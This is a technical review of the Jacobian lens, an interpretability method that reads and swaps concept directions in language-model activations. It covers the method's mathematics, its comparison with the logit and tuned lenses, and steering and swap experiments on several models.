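Gurnee and colleagues based the limit of 25 on how many lens vectors were useful for reconstructing activations. They added lens vectors until another one improved the reconstruction less than adding another vector did when they used random directions instead. The typical stopping point was close to zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the workspace layers. The stopping point varied between contexts, and they call the choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary. Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, since several vectors can jointly represent one.

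These vectors account for only a small part of an activation. At the typical stopping point, they explained at most 10 percent more of the variance than the random directions did. The point in the J-space nearest to the activation is called its J-space component, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. A readout therefore describes only part of the activation, even when every word in it is right.

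The formal definition is slightly inconsistent. The main text requires nonnegative weights, but the appendix measures the distance from an activation to the J-space by orthogonal projection onto the span of $k$ lens vectors, which allows negative weights, so the two can give different components for the same activation. The appendix uses this distance to compare lenses. Two J-spaces count as close if they approximate the model's real activations about equally well, even if they share no vectors.

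### Writing with lens vectors

Researchers can steer along a lens vector to make its concept more or less prominent, or ablate the vector. Because lens vectors overlap, either change also affects the scores of related tokens.

To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues used a coordinate swap. They put the lens vectors of a source token $s$ and a target token $t$ side by side in a matrix with two columns, $V = [v_s \; v_t]$, and compute

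$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Multiplying $h$ by $V^\dagger$ gives the weights $c_s$ and $c_t$ that bring $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$ closest to $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps these two weights.

For example, take $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $h = (3.6, 0.8, 5)$. The weights are 3 and 1, because $3v_s + v_t = (3.6, 0.8, 0)$. Exchanging them gives $v_s + 3v_t = (2.8, 2.4, 0)$, so the patched activation is $(2.8, 2.4, 5)$. The third coordinate, which is perpendicular to both lens vectors, stays at 5. If we had used the dot products, 3.6 and 2.8, as the weights, we would have counted the overlap between the vectors twice.

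If the target concept is absent at first, the swap removes the source and puts an equal weight on the target. A factor $\alpha$ scales the change, so with $\alpha = 2$ the swap subtracts and adds twice as much. Swapping "spider" for "ant" can change a model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. Researchers usually make the swap at every token position and in a band of layers, so the changes can accumulate. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, found that swaps were easy to overdo in smaller models, where changing fewer layers worked better.

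Reading and writing use the same vector, but rescaling the model's coordinates affects writing and not reading. Rescaling, as in the example where $h_2$ was stored at a tenth of its size, changes the lens vector and the activation in ways that cancel, so the score $v_c \cdot h$ stays the same. Adding $v_c$ to the activation has a different effect in the new coordinates, because the direction of steepest increase depends on how we measure length. The sparse decomposition also depends on how we measure length, since it minimizes an ordinary distance. The lens is therefore better justified mathematically as a way to score tokens than as a way to pick the vector that *is* a concept.

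### Three earlier methods

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens where $J_\ell = I$, which omits the effect of the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on a prompt about the color of the fourth planet from the Sun. The Jacobian lens returned "color" in the early workspace layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

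The next test used six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The score reflected how highly each lens ranked the concept at its best layer. The Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six sets. The margin was modest for two-step factual questions and for passages that evoke an unnamed idea, and larger for arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words and prompts in other languages.

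In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda attributes most of the Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens to later tokens. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves facts about Jordan at his surname. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word there but likely to appear soon after, and the Jacobian lens includes effects on both the next token and later ones. Versions of the lens limited to the current position perform only slightly better than the logit lens. Nanda notes that this comparison may understate their advantage, because a score based on the best layer doesn't reflect whether a lens finds a concept in earlier layers, where Gurnee and colleagues saw a clearer advantage.

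**The tuned lens** learns its map from data. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) to correct for the unreliability of the logit lens, and tested it on models with up to 20 billion parameters. For each layer, it learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

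According to the *Tuned Lens* software documentation, training minimizes the KL divergence between the tuned lens's prediction and the model's final one. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network.

But the lens that best predicts the output can miss the steps that lead to it. On the planet prompt, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" ranked lower. The tuned lens also scored below both other lenses at recovering intermediate concepts. Its advantage over the logit lens in the early layers came from $b_\ell$, a constant that is the same for every input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed $b_\ell$, the two lenses made almost identical predictions in those layers.

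According to Nanda, a regression shows what the final layer tends to contain when the model represents basketball, including everything the later layers associate with it. A Jacobian instead shows what the model would be more likely to output if that representation were very slightly stronger, a change too small to set off much further processing.

Stein's lemma implies that the average Jacobian would equal the matrix from a least-squares regression if activations followed a normal distribution and were independent of everything else that affects the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this connection to explain why an averaged Jacobian can come close to the best linear readout, and works out corrections for activations that are not normal. Neither condition holds in a language model. The lack of independence matters most for Nanda's point, because a regression, unlike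 a derivative, attributes to an activation effects that come from other parts of the text.

**Per-relation Jacobians** came before the Jacobian lens. Hernandez and colleagues used derivatives to build a separate linear map for each relation, from the model's representation of a subject to its representation of the matching object. For instance, the map for "plays instrument" takes "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Each map gives a specific answer, but the researcher has to choose the relation in advance. The Jacobian lens uses one map per layer for all contexts, so it can reveal a concept the researcher wasn't looking for, though only if the vocabulary has a single token for it.

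### The cost of fitting a lens

For each prompt, fitting the lens requires one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream. With GPT-2 medium and 1,000 prompts, this takes a little over six hours on one modest graphics processor.

Far fewer prompts can be enough. Gurnee and colleagues varied the number from 1 to 1,000 on Sonnet 4.5 and found that the lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10, and that adding more improved it modestly. A few prompts can be enough partly because each one supplies thousands of pairs of positions, though neighboring pairs are far from independent. According to the guide to Anthropic's code, *jacobian-lens*, about 100 prompts are enough for a usable lens.

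Nanda considers the method feasible even for frontier models if it uses 10 prompts. The figures in *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* support this. Fitting the lens for that 950-billion-parameter model took 18.6 hours on two machines with eight processors each. At the same speed, one of the machines could process 10 prompts in about an hour and a half. The work is also easy to divide because the lens is an average. Each machine fitted a lens on its own 125 prompts, and the final lens was the mean of the two.

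Researchers fit the lens only once for each version of a model, without labeled data, and can reuse it whatever they study. The lens can be large. Inkling's covers 65 layers and contains about 2.5 billion numbers. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models with up to 70 billion parameters.

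## What survives when Jacobians are averaged over contexts?

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Raising the first by 1 always adds 1 to a token's logit. Raising the second by 1 adds 4 in half of all contexts and subtracts 4 in the rest. The gradient of the logit is then $(1, 4)$ or $(1, -4)$, and the average, which is the token's lens vector, is $(1, 0)$. The lens vector has a zero for the second coordinate, even though that coordinate's effect is four times as large as the first's in every context. For an activation of $(0, 2)$, the lens gives the token a score of zero, while the activation's first-order contribution to the logit is 8 or −8.

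A direction missing from the average may therefore have no effect, or it may have large effects that cancel. Averaging the squared effects tells these cases apart, because squares can't cancel. Here the averages are 1 and 16. The causal probes of Shafran and Geva use such an average, since $G = J^\top F J$ is quadratic in the Jacobian. But squaring discards the sign, so the average shows that the prediction responds to a direction, but not which words the direction favors.

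The averaged Jacobian exactly preserves the expected first-order effect of a push. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* gives a short proof, which holds the scale factor of the final normalization fixed. If we add the same push $\delta$ in every context $c$, the logit changes by about $g_c \cdot \delta$, where $g_c$ is the gradient in that context. The mean of these changes is the dot product of the mean gradient and $\delta$, so a push along the lens vector raises the logit most on average, however much the gradients differ between contexts. In the example, a unit push along $(1, 0)$ adds 1 in every context. The best direction for half of the contexts, $(0.24, 0.97)$, adds 4.12 in those contexts but subtracts 3.64 in the others, for a mean of 0.24.

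### When the average equals a regression

The proof applies to small changes to an activation, but the lens multiplies the averaged Jacobian by the whole activation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* justifies this with Stein's lemma, which connects average slopes to least-squares regression. Let $f(h)$ be the average final residual stream at the current and later positions, treated as a function of the activation $h$ alone. Let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the activations, and let $p(h)$ be their probability density.

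1. The linear map that best predicts $f(h)$ from $h$, together with a constant, has the slope $W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$.
2. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to the density. For output $i$ and coordinate $j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p\,dh = -\int f_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh$$

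as long as $f_i\,p$ goes to zero far from the origin.

3. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, this becomes $\mathbb{E}[J] = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)^\top]$, where $s = \nabla \log p$.
4. For a normal (Gaussian) distribution, $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(h)\,(h-\mu)^\top\right]\Sigma^{-1} = W^*$$

The average slope of a function can equal its least-squares slope even when the function isn't linear. For example, if $f(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 1)$ and $h$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the derivative is 0 for 84 percent of the values and 1 for the other 16 percent. The average slope is therefore 0.16, which is also the least-squares slope.

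Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because they have heavy tails and a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Such outliers strongly affect a regression. If one value of $h$ in a hundred came from a normal distribution ten times as wide, the average slope in the ReLU example would still be 0.16, but the least-squares slope would rise to 0.31.

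*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives a formula for each of the two errors involved. One is the error that remains even with the best linear map, because no linear map can reproduce curvature. The other is the gap between the two slopes. Writing $s(h)$ as its Gaussian value plus a remainder $r(h)$ gives

$$W^* - \mathbb{E}[J] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(h) - \mathbb{E}f)\,r(h)^\top\right]$$

This gap between the slopes is zero if the activations are Gaussian or the function is linear.

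The paper computes the total squared error by adding the squared size of this matrix to the squared error of the best linear map. That sum is correct only if $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix. In general, an error in the slope adds more to the total along directions in which the activations vary more. In Qwen3-8B, both terms were smaller in layers closer to the output, and so was the measured error of the lens. This fits the noisy readouts in early layers, but it's weak support for the theory, because almost any approximation improves when it has fewer layers to replace.

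The equality also applies only to the slope. A regression includes a constant term, which the Jacobian lens lacks, so even if activations were perfectly Gaussian, the lens would not give the best linear prediction of the final residual stream.

### Derivative or regression?

Where the conditions of Stein's result hold, the Jacobian lens and the tuned lens give the same matrix. This weakens Nanda's argument that the Jacobian lens finds intermediate concepts better because a derivative, unlike a regression, describes a change too small to set off further processing. If the matrices are the same, the size of the change cannot explain a difference between the methods. In the ReLU example, a tiny push almost never switches the ReLU on, but the ReLU is already on in 16 percent of cases, and the average derivative includes those cases. An averaged Jacobian therefore contains some of the associations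 that later layers compute, in proportion to how often they are already computing them.

Even when everything is Gaussian and linear, regression and the Jacobian can give different results if an activation is correlated with the rest of the text. Suppose the output is $y = h + 2c$, where $c$ is information at another position, $h$ and $c$ both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, but the least-squares slope is 2, because a high $h$ usually comes with a high $c$. Similarly, an article about a basketball player tends to mention teams and stadiums elsewhere, so the regression slope for the activation at the player's name includes some of their influence. Backpropagation avoids this error by holding the other inputs fixed. The derivation above avoids it only by treating $f$ as a function of $h$ alone, which would have a slope of 2 in this example.

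Nanda's conclusion can therefore be right, but the reason would be outliers and correlated context more than the size of the push. There is little direct evidence. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, averaged Jacobians over eight examples of a single relation. The resulting map reproduced the predictions of GPT-J, an open model, better than a regression fitted to eight examples. But eight examples are too few to determine the thousands of unknowns in each row of the regression's matrix, while each Jacobian supplies a complete matrix. The result shows that derivatives need less data, but it doesn't establish that they would still be better than regression if data were plentiful.

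Gurnee and colleagues used enough data to compare the Jacobian lens with the tuned lens, but the two lenses differed in more than the use of derivatives. The tuned lens also included a constant term, had a different training objective and targeted only the next token. A cleaner test would fit a regression to the same average of later residual streams that the Jacobian lens approximates.

Hernandez and colleagues found that their averaged Jacobians also underestimated the size of changes, and they suspected that layer normalization was the cause. For GPT-J, they multiplied the matrix by 2.25 to compensate. A common factor like this would not affect the Jacobian lens's readouts, but it would affect predictions of how far a logit will move.

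### A few pairs of positions dominate

Some Jacobians count for much more than others in the average, simply because they are larger. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measures this with the Jacobian energy of a source position $t$ and a target position $t'$:

$$E_\ell(t, t') = \left\lVert \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \right\rVert^2$$

In Qwen3-8B, total energy was highest in early layers. Within each layer, a small share of the pairs held most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth. The high-energy pairs formed two patterns. In one, the target was at or near the source position, so the activation mainly affected the next few tokens. The paper calls these pairs short horizons. In the other, a single position affected many later ones or was affected by many earlier ones. The paper calls such positions sparse concepts and suggests that they explain how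 an average over all later positions can still yield a few definite words.

Energy exaggerates the imbalance because it squares the Jacobians. Suppose an entry of the Jacobian is 20 for one pair and 0.1 for each of 99 others. The first pair has 99.8 percent of the energy but contributes only 67 percent of the average. Energy also doesn't account for cancellation, since two large Jacobians that are negatives of each other both have high energy but together add nothing to the average.

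The architecture gives same-position pairs an advantage because their Jacobian contains the identity matrix, which is the same in every context, so averaging leaves it unchanged. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* notes that if the layers have random weights, the lens's matrix is close to the identity, which would make it roughly a logit lens. Near the top of a trained model, where the remaining layers add little, we should expect energy to concentrate on same-position pairs whatever the model has learned.

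The two patterns also don't correspond neatly to two kinds of readout. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* reports that removing all same-position pairs from the average made the lens worse at predicting the next token, as expected. But the lens also revealed intermediate concepts at fewer combinations of layer and position, an average of 15.0 per prompt instead of 18.7.

### Coherence

Ostrow and colleagues start from a different problem, which is that an average of matrices may not resemble any of them. Suppose that in half of the contexts the Jacobian triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, and in the other half it triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. The average doubles both coordinates, so it has no most sensitive direction, even though the Jacobian in each context has one.

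They checked real Jacobians in four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using 768 matrices per model from texts that included code, recipes, contracts and Wikipedia articles in six languages. In a plot based on the 100 largest singular values, the average lay apart from the individual matrices. They measured only the effect on the following token's position, so their average leaves out the identity matrix that same-position pairs share. The lens's own average includes it and may be more typical of the matrices it averages.

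To describe what does survive, they split the effect of a direction into three factors. Let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from an activation to the final residual stream $\tau$ tokens later. For a direction $v$ of length 1:

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau} K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert \mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}$$

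**Magnitude**, $a$, is the average size of the effect, ignoring its direction.

**Lag coherence**, $\rho_\tau$, is 1 if a push has the same kind of effect on the output at every later position, and lower if the effects partly cancel. For example, if a push adds 3 to some output at the next position and subtracts 1 at the one after, the average effect is 1 and the average size is 2, so the lag coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. Ostrow and colleagues expect a document's topic to be coherent and a word's grammatical type not to be.

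**Context coherence**, $\rho_c$, is 1 if the effect is the same in every context. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" would lower it. In this section's opening example, the first coordinate has a magnitude of 1 and a context coherence of 1, while the second has a magnitude of 4 and a context coherence of 0.

When we multiply the three factors, the denominators cancel and leave $\lVert J_\ell v \rVert$, where $J_\ell$ is the averaged Jacobian. Its largest singular value is therefore

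$$\sigma_1 = \max_{\lVert v\rVert = 1}\; \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

The later singular vectors maximize the same product while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. A token's lens vector is a weighted sum of these singular vectors. Each vector's weight is its singular value times the dot product between the direction of the output change it produces and the token's row of the unembedding. Coherent directions therefore get more weight in each token's lens vector, unless they are unrelated to that token.

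The formula is an identity, like the product of capacity, responsiveness and alignment, so it is always true and predicts nothing by itself. It also measures effects on the final residual stream before normalization, and measuring there gave a misleading ranking in Gemma-4-31B.

Ostrow and colleagues use the theory to comment on Gurnee and colleagues' finding that lens vectors explain little of the variance in activations. None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along $v$. In the opening example, the activations could vary almost entirely along the first coordinate, or hardly at all along it, without changing the average Jacobian. The theory is therefore compatible with the 10 percent that Gurnee and colleagues reported, but would be equally compatible with 90 percent.

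### Testing the theory on a solvable problem

To test whether a trained network's lens follows these factors, Ostrow and colleagues used a task in which they could set each factor. The task has three hidden variables, each a position on a ring. At every step, each variable either moves along its ring in a regular way or, with some probability, jumps to a random place. One token in five reveals the positions of all three variables, and the rest are blank. To predict the next token, a model has to store the last revealed positions and use them to estimate the current ones.

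The best possible predictor for this task is a Bayes filter, a procedure that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Its Jacobian has an exact formula. At each step without new evidence, the belief about a variable shrinks by a factor $|\alpha|$, because the variable may have jumped, and rotates by an angle $\theta$, because the variable moves. A revealed position replaces the old belief, which ends the influence of earlier evidence. If $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a reveal and $r = |\alpha|(1-\varepsilon)$, the variable's weight in the lens is

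$$\sigma = \frac{|\alpha|\,r}{|1 - r e^{i\theta}|}$$

The denominator is $1 - r$ for a variable that stays fixed and $1 + r$ for one that moves to the opposite side of its ring at every step. The sign is positive for the moving variable because a piece of evidence pushes its successive predictions in opposite directions. With the experiment's values, the moving variable has only 24 percent of the weight, although the model can predict both variables equally well and needs to track both.

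The experimenters then trained transformers with two layers on the same process and ranked the singular vectors of their lenses:

| What differed between the variables | Predicted factor | Order in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of not jumping: 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | Magnitude: 1.50, 1.23, 0.82 | As predicted in every training run |
| Rotation per step: 0°, 90°, 180° | Lag coherence: 1, 0.35, 0.24 | As predicted, except in one run after the first layer |
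| Share of observations inverted: 0, 12.5, 50 percent | Context coherence: 1, 0.75, 0 | As predicted, but with more noise |

The last row recreates the cancellation in the opening example. A visible key in the token before each observation determines whether the observation shows the variable's true state or the opposite one. The variable remains fully trackable, but observations push the prediction one way as often as the other when half of them are inverted.

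The transformers' measured context coherence was much higher than predicted for the variable with a predicted value of 0, and lower than predicted for the other two. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers tend to handle context through computations that don't themselves depend on context. The first layer's attention block could make this possible by reading the key and undoing the inversion, so that everything above it can treat the variable the same way in all contexts. That can't explain the high value at the embeddings, which come before any attention.

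A stricter test used the formula to predict the persistence (the probability of not jumping) at which a variable that stayed fixed would overtake one that rotated. In the Bayes filter, the switch happened at the predicted persistence. In 220 trained transformers, it happened within about 0.07 of the prediction, too early at one layer and too late at the other.

These results show that coherence can determine what a lens ranks first in a trained network. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models, and the variables were independent and had known properties. Nobody has a list of a large language model's variables to compare with the ranking.

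### A useful average of different directions

Shafran and Geva found that the best directions for a concept in different contexts mostly have a cosine similarity below 0.2, so the directions seem to have little in common for the lens's average to capture.

A similarity of 0.2 is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. If many directions of length 1 have a similarity of $\rho$ with one another, each has a similarity of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with their average, which is 0.32 for $\rho = 0.1$. Each direction is closer to the average than to the other directions because averaging cancels the parts that differ and keeps the part they share.

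Shafran and Geva's best directions can also vary between contexts when the gradients don't. They maximize a concept's probability for a given disturbance of the whole prediction, so they change whenever the sensitive directions change. Suppose the gradient of the concept's probability is $(1, 1)$ in two contexts, but the diagonal matrix $G$, which describes the prediction's sensitivity to each coordinate, has diagonal entries 100 and 1 in the first context and 1 and 100 in the second. The best directions are then $(0.01, 1)$ and $(1, 0.01)$, which are almost perpendicular. The average gradient, $(1, 1)$, raises the probability in both contexts. In each context, it has about 20 percent of the best direction's alignment, compared with 10 percent for the best direction from the other context.

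A lens vector can therefore work in most contexts while being far from the most efficient choice in any of them. The steering tests in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* are consistent with this. The experimenters added the lens vectors of 300 words, one at a time, halfway through each of 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, 92 to 100 percent of the words became the most likely of 1,500 candidates when their vectors were added. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52 percent at that depth but 98.7 percent at a later layer. The overlaps between lens vectors also predicted which other words would become more likely, with an average rank correlation of 0.70.

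The experimenters made each steering vector as long as a typical activation and added it at every position from the 17th onward. With interventions this strong, even a modest component shared across contexts could be enough to succeed, so the high success rates don't contradict the low similarity between contexts.

Averaging over a narrower set of contexts should preserve more of what they have in common. Hernandez and colleagues averaged over one relation at a time, and their maps matched GPT-J's predictions more than 60 percent of the time for almost half of 47 relations. Misleading contexts also affected the maps less than they affected the model's own answers. Each of 11,891 prompts repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had GPT-J complete the same sentence. The model ranked the true answer first in 2 percent of cases. Applying the relation's map to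 the activation at the subject, "England" in this example, ranked it first in 54 percent.

However, none of the linear methods tested matched more than 6 percent of GPT-J's predictions of companies' chief executives, even though the model could correctly name them for 69 companies. For that relation, averaging Jacobians only over prompts with the same question was not enough to reproduce the model's predictions.

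## Does intervening on these directions change the prediction as expected?

In the steering tests on 19 models, adding a word's lens vector usually made the model more likely to say the word. But lens vectors are built to do that, so we learn little from this about how the model reasons. A harder test is to replace a concept that the model uses but never says, then check whether the answer changes to fit the new concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes several such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Most use the coordinate swap, which exchanges an activation's weights on two lens vectors.

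### Naming an item from a category

Gurnee and colleagues first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they swapped the lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every token position, it answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, choosing replacements at random from items outside the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement was among the model's top five answers after the swap in 88 percent of trials.

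This could simply be steering, since enough of any lens vector should make a model say the word. To check whether the model's own representation of a concept has the same effect, they built one without the lens. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Sparse decomposition then split this vector into a J-space component, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps:

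| Direction used in the swap | Replacement in the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder | 5% |

When they also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

The low figure for the remainder largely follows from the Jacobian. Subtracting the best-fitting lens vectors leaves a vector nearly perpendicular to them, so its average first-order effect on those words' logits is close to zero. The experiment shows that the remainder also has little effect in a full run, where later layers could have turned it into the word nonlinearly.

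In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added a single lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", throughout the user's message and tested whether the model could name the concept in its reply. The prompt told the model that a researcher might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what the thought was about. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. In the "lightning" example, it did not say the word until the point in its reply where it named the thought.

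A constant push toward the word could produce this timing, although they take it as evidence that the vector does more than that. Shafran and Geva's responsiveness factor implies that a push has little effect where the context makes a word very unlikely, and almost any noun is plausible only where the reply names the thought.

### Questions with a hidden step

A model has to identify the animal before it can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. Gurnee and colleagues tested 50 such two-hop questions, replacing each hidden concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the new concept became the top prediction in 54 percent of trials on Haiku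 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

If the swap only made the word "ant" likelier, the model should say "ant", not "6". Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found in *MicroLens* that making a word likelier and changing an answer that depends on it don't always occur together. They gave Gemma-3-4B a country and had it name the capital. In one test, they pushed the activation at the last token towards a chosen capital to make the model say it. Pushing along the capital's row of the unembedding, the direction the logit lens uses, worked at least 90 percent of the time from layer 7 of 34 onward. Pushing along the capital's lens vector did not reach that rate until layer 28.

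The other test swapped one country for another at the first country's token. This time the lens vectors worked better than the unembedding rows. At layer 20, they made the model produce the new country's capital in 73 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent for the unembedding rows. Lens vectors can therefore redirect an inference at layers where they are poor at making the model output their own words.

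This seems to conflict with the earlier steering tests, in which lens vectors worked well halfway through most models. But those tests changed many positions at once and ranked only a limited set of words. Zahedi and colleagues changed a single activation and required the word to rank above every other word in the vocabulary.

#### Does the vector already contain the answer?

The lens vector for "ant" might overlap with the one for "6", in which case swapping "spider" for "ant" would insert the answer directly. If that explained the effect, this swap should take effect at the same depth as swapping "8" for "6". Gurnee and colleagues applied both kinds of swap over different ranges of layers, and the swap of the hidden concept typically took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

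Nanda considers a subtler possibility, that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could add this direction to one for capital cities and get "Paris" without ever identifying France. Swapping "France" would then work because it changed the shared direction, and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the hidden concept was much more effective than swapping the answer, so Nanda thinks this explanation is unlikely. But on some prompts in Qwen3.6-27B, Nanda's team found the two swaps about equally effective.

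Zahedi and colleagues tested Gemma on prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they replaced "Texas" with "California" at the token "Dallas", Gemma answered "Sacramento". Such replacements worked for 92 percent of pairs of US cities and 98 percent of pairs of cities elsewhere, though the researchers added the new word at four times the strength of the old one. Replacing the city itself, such as Dallas with Oakland, worked less often (65 percent for US pairs and 85 percent for the others). This suggests later computation relies more on the state or country than on the city.

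A successful swap shows that the model can use a hidden concept to reach the answer, but not that it normally does. For cities outside the United States, the lens usually found the capital no later than the country at the last token, as we would expect if the model had memorized which capital goes with each city. Yet swapping the country still succeeded almost every time.

The position of the swap also matters, because swaps at the last token only made the new word itself more likely. The lens also showed "Texas" at the last token of the Dallas question, but swapping it for "California" there made the model answer "California" instead of the state's capital. Across all US pairs, swaps at the last token gave the new state's capital at most 8 percent of the time.

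#### Probes built without the lens

These swaps all used lens vectors, so they don't show whether another representation of the hidden concept would work equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built probes without the lens and tested them on 90 two-hop prompts. To build the probe for China, for example, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through various clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the hidden concepts. They split each probe into a J-space component, made from 25 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance.

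| Direction used in the swap | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

A small part of each probe therefore had most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the fall to 6 percent that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. Holding the coordinates at their original values blocks this route, but it also keeps restoring the original concept, which pushes the model toward the old answer and counteracts the remainder. A fairer test would hold the coordinates at values that favor neither concept.

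Lens vectors also had larger effects than directions from other lenses. In all three Claude models, swaps along lens vectors changed the answer more often than swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. On two-hop questions, ablating the hidden concept's lens vector changed the prediction about twice as much, measured by KL divergence. So a direction can be associated with the right word without producing the full effect.

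### Rhymes, choices and arithmetic

Hidden concepts can also include plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme and chosen "morning" to lead up to it.

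Nanda finds this convincing, but steering could explain part of it. The lens vectors of related words overlap, so a push towards "light" may directly raise the logit of "morning". A single couplet can't rule this out.

Another example used a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of "small". The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the English words for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). The model may therefore have computed the antonym partly in English. But Nanda expects English and Chinese words with the same meaning to have similar vectors, in which case swapping the English words would partly swap the Chinese ones too.

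The result of an experiment in which the model chose between A and B is harder to explain in other ways. The prompt contained a history of choices ending in A, a statement that the latest outcome had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider whether to repeat or switch. The model had to answer with one letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. Swapping these directions between the two cases changed the answer from A to B in the happy case and from B to A in the sad case. "Switch" implies B only because the last choice was A, so overlap between the vectors is an unlikely explanation. Nanda has no good alternative explanation.

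In the arithmetic example, Opus 4.5 correctly completed "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, rose in the lens's rankings together with 49 through the early workspace layers, but 21 reached the top first, at about layer 71 on the scale from 0 to 100. It was followed by 42 about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers.

This order might be an artifact of the lens, so Gurnee and colleagues also patched activations. They found that each number affected the computation at the depth where the lens had shown it. According to Nanda, concept vectors made from differences between average activations gave the same result, which makes an artifact less likely. The boundaries between the steps may be less sharp than they look, because the analysis covered only 25 evenly spaced layers.

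### One swap under many questions

If a lens vector represents a concept in a general format, swapping it for another concept's vector should work whatever the question. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and Sonnet 4.5 gave the answers for China. They then tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and 12 pairs of concepts per question. The right answer for the new concept was the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. *J-Space* notes that this is meaningful evidence that different computations reuse the representation, but that control over the answer is far from perfect.

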